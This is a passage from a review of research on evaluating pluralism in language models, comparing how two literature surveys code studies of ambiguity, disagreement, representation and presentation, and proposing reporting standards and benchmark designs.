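Few papers test whether a model can tell ambiguous input from polyphonic input, or identify what divides readers. Khurana and colleagues count only the work by Liu and colleagues on ambiguous sentences as an explicit test of D3. Other studies examined which words most influenced a model's prediction, or compared its performance across causes of disagreement. Khurana and colleagues suggest combining the word-influence method with people's own annotations of the reasons, to check whether a model predicts correctly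 for the right reasons.

Researchers have mostly studied ambiguity and polyphony separately, although a single comment can have both. A model that handles each well alone might still fail on a comment like "Wow, they are such a great community" by asking for the missing context without acknowledging that people would disagree even with that context.

No paper in the review measures how a failure on one desideratum affects a later one. To test how identifying the reason correctly (D3) affects a model's predictions (D4), an experiment could give the model the correct reason for a random half of the items and check whether its predictions improve. Comparing prediction errors on items where the model identified the reason correctly and incorrectly would not be enough, because difficult items could cause both failures.

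Most metrics need a fixed list of answers, and only five rows of the table include a measure designed for free text. One such measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one answer to another. The judge is often a language model, and Khurana and colleagues cite evidence that such judges can be swayed by an answer's length or position, or can favour their own writing.

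**Presentation.** For tests of D7, Khurana and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems.

Some researchers want better data, including measures of how diverse each text's annotators are. Without these measures, a model could pass every test while being compared with only a narrow group of people.

### Which conclusions survive recoding

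The review's text and table disagree in several places. According to the text, no paper explicitly evaluates D2, but the table marks three. One is the *Modular Pluralism* paper, and the other two are studies that sorted disagreements by type, one by Jiang and de Marneffe and one by Sandri and colleagues. The text describes such studies as comparing a model's performance across human-labelled types of subjectivity, or using datasets built for one type. The model never has to identify the type, so zero is the better count for D2. For D3, the text lists one explicit evaluation, but the table marks six.

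Other papers seem to have too few marks. The text cites Homayounirad and colleagues' work on identifying subjective arguments as an example of testing D1, but the table marks it only for D4. An early workshop version of OvertonBench is also marked only for D4, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues state in its abstract that they measure "the extent to which diverse viewpoints are represented". That is very close to the definition of D6, so the paper qualifies for D6 even if only explicit aims count.

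The next table shows how far the counts move under stricter and more generous rules.

| | Strict count | Generous count | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 7 | 8 | The generous count adds Homayounirad and colleagues |
| D2 | 0 | 3 | The strict count requires the model to identify the type |
| D3 | 1 | 6 | The strict count requires an explicit test of reasons |
| D4 | 41 | 57 | The strict count includes only predictions for particular people or groups |
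| D5 | 5 | 14 | The generous count adds papers that measure distance from the full human distribution |
| D6 | 14 | 24 | The generous count adds OvertonBench and every paper that compares a model with particular groups |
| D7 | 0 | 0 | |

Prediction remains the most studied property even when its strict count is compared with the generous count for representation. It leads partly because it is defined so broadly that nearly any comparison between a model and human labels can count as prediction. D2 and D3 also remain neglected.

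The order in the middle of the list is less certain. Calibration could rank below recognising reasons or well above it, depending on whether a paper has to name calibration as its goal to be counted. Khurana and colleagues say their figures give only a general idea of current practice, and that caution is necessary for these desiderata.

Recoding can't correct for papers that the search missed. The listed search terms don't include "ambiguity", "explanation" or "user study", which studies of D2, D3 and D7 might use. The table omits both the 2024 work on making language models handle ambiguity explicitly and the 2025 interviews with users of a voting-advice chatbot. The zero for D7 therefore shows only that the language-technology papers in this sample did not test presentation. Including "persona prompting" as a search term probably increased the share of papers about predicting particular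 people or groups.

Another review, by Xu and Jurgens, supports the finding about D2 and D3, though it covers how researchers build models of disagreement rather than how they evaluate them. Xu and Jurgens found that most methods represent differences among annotators, while ambiguity in the text and problems with the task receive too little attention. A model that cannot represent ambiguity separately from annotators' views is unlikely to tell the two apart. Xu and Jurgens also describe most fairness evaluations as descriptive rather than normative. Such an evaluation might show that a model predicts one group's judgments less accurately than another's without setting a limit on the acceptable gap.

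### Whose judgments the evaluations use

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available up to October 14, 2026, and asked which kind of pluralism each one tests and whose judgments define success. Only nine of these works also appear in Khurana and colleagues' table, so the two reviews provide largely separate evidence.

To enter their main comparison, a paper had to test Overton, steerable or distributional pluralism against data from an identifiable population. Twenty-nine papers qualified. Some tested more than one combination of aim and population, which produced 38 entries:

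| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

"Whole population" here means any population the researchers did not divide further, such as a sample of US adults. A country counts separately only if the evaluation compares countries or asks the model about a particular one.

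The most important result is the two zeros in the first row, which mean that no eligible paper tests whether an answer covers the range of views within a particular country or demographic group. A model could cover most opinions in a national sample but miss a disagreement among older immigrants, for example, and none of the four Overton evaluations would detect it.

The two reviews classify OpinionQA, the survey benchmark by Santurkar and colleagues, differently. Khurana and colleagues coded it as testing prediction and representation. The later review gives it three entries, because it compares models with the American public, compares them with demographic groups, and tests whether models can be steered towards those groups. These entries make clear that a mark for D6 can mean that a study compares groups, without showing that any single answer includes several viewpoints.

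But the requirements of Wu and Bodhwani's comparison exclude much relevant research. They left out 41 works, including studies of individuals, invented personas and online communities. The largest group, 16 works, defined an aim or perspective but did not specify whose judgments the model should match. The comparison also has no column for individual annotators, the most common target in Khurana and colleagues' table.

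The searches and coding also have weaknesses. Some searches looked for particular works by their exact titles, and only one person coded the papers, so agreement between coders could not be measured. Some decisions about Overton pluralism are debatable. The reinforcement-learning study by Fu and colleagues counts as an Overton evaluation, although a language model wrote most of its reference viewpoints before people reviewed them. *Modular Pluralism* and VITAL check answers against a similar list of viewpoints, but the comparison includes them only for steerable and distributional pluralism.

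Wu and Bodhwani themselves consider another of the four Overton entries borderline, because its stated aim is distributional pluralism. Removing that entry and the study by Fu and colleagues would leave two, while adding *Modular Pluralism* and VITAL would give six. Either way, Overton pluralism would have far fewer entries than either of the other aims.

Another of the review's findings is less stable because it depends on which papers are counted. Of all 38 entries, 17 evaluate models by country and 14 by subgroup. Among peer-reviewed papers alone, the order reverses, with 6 entries for countries and 14 for subgroups. The other 11 country evaluations are preprints and workshop papers, many of them recent.

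### A minimum standard for reporting results

Wu and Bodhwani propose that every paper on pluralism should report:

- which kind of pluralism it claims to test
- whose judgments define success, and how the researchers sampled those people
- how the researchers collected the judgments and the answers that people could choose from
- how they obtained the model's answers or probabilities
- which metric tests the claim

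A paper that draws conclusions about subgroups should report the number of people in each subgroup and the uncertainty of its estimates alongside the overall score.

The full version of OvertonBench meets most of this standard in a few sentences. Poole-Dayan and colleagues state their aim, the population they sampled, how they collected opinions and ratings, and how they calculate coverage. Because they say the sample came from the United States, readers can tell that the result doesn't apply to Brazil or to Americans over 70 in particular.

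Evaluations also need to describe the answers raters could choose from, which is easy to overlook. Even a diverse group of raters can't make up for a narrow set of answers. Suppose a model writes two replies to a question about car-free streets, and neither mentions disabled residents. If a thousand people from varied backgrounds chose between the replies, the data still wouldn't show how many of them wanted that concern included.

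The standard covers only part of what Khurana and colleagues ask for. A paper could follow it without distinguishing ambiguous texts from polyphonic ones or testing what users learn from an answer. Separately, Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers who claim that a model captures people's reasons to provide evidence about those reasons as well as the answers.

A proposed benchmark would fill the empty cells in the comparison. Researchers would put the same contested question to several well-sampled groups, collect viewpoints from each, and ask members which viewpoints they consider relevant or defensible. This would show which views have support across groups and which have it mainly in one. A model would get no credit for attributing a stereotypical opinion to a group unless members of that group supported it. The design is demanding because each group needs enough participants to reveal its own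 minorities.

### What has changed since March 2026

The gap in testing free text has narrowed the most. Like Khurana and colleagues before them, Mundada and colleagues observed that existing evaluations concentrate on multiple-choice and question-answering tasks, and they built PluralEval to test written answers. Majer and colleagues extended such tests from single points to whole perspectives. They found that models differ considerably in how much prompting changes their results, so a test with a single prompt may misjudge a model.

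The 2026 review's table omits some relevant work published slightly earlier. *PERSPECTRA* (February 2026) combines debates from Kialo, a website that arranges arguments for and against a claim in a tree, with the more varied language of Reddit discussions. It expresses each opinion in several ways, so evaluators can check whether a model recognises two differently worded comments as the same view. Any automatic measure of coverage needs this ability. The full OvertonBench study is also relevant because it asks people directly whether a written answer represents them.

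These benchmarks still need reliable judges. PluralEval uses a model to match answers with opinions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a high rank correlation between their AI judge's results and human results, but they recommend the judge as a proxy for human assessment, not a replacement. Free-text evaluation now has several workable designs, but the automatic versions still need to be checked against human studies.

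Evaluations have made some progress on testing whether models recognise contested questions (D1). In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* (2026), Fane and Surdeanu tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The claims concern factual questions whose answers depend on which sources or authorities a person accepts, such as who owns a disputed territory. No model reliably acknowledged the disputes, and turning on reasoning mode hurt more than it helped. The test also partly covers D7, because the model has to mention the dispute in its answer, but a model can do that without describing the positions fairly or knowing how many people hold each one.

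Research on reasons (D3) has also grown. Machidon and colleagues (2026) compared moral judgments and found that models can agree with people's verdicts while giving different reasons. Comparing reasons is a more direct test than looking for influential words, but it doesn't establish whether correcting a model's reasons would improve its predictions. The effect of early failures on later steps therefore remains mostly unmeasured.

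For D7, recent user studies have measured trust and perceived balance, and Vishwarupe and colleagues have scored how models respond when users push back. None of these studies compares different ways of presenting the same disagreement and then tests what readers understood.

Evaluations have made the least progress on distinguishing ambiguous from polyphonic input (D2). The new free-text benchmarks collect viewpoints without separating people who interpret a question differently from people who interpret it the same way but disagree. A model's coverage score therefore falls by the same amount whether it omits an interpretation or an opinion.
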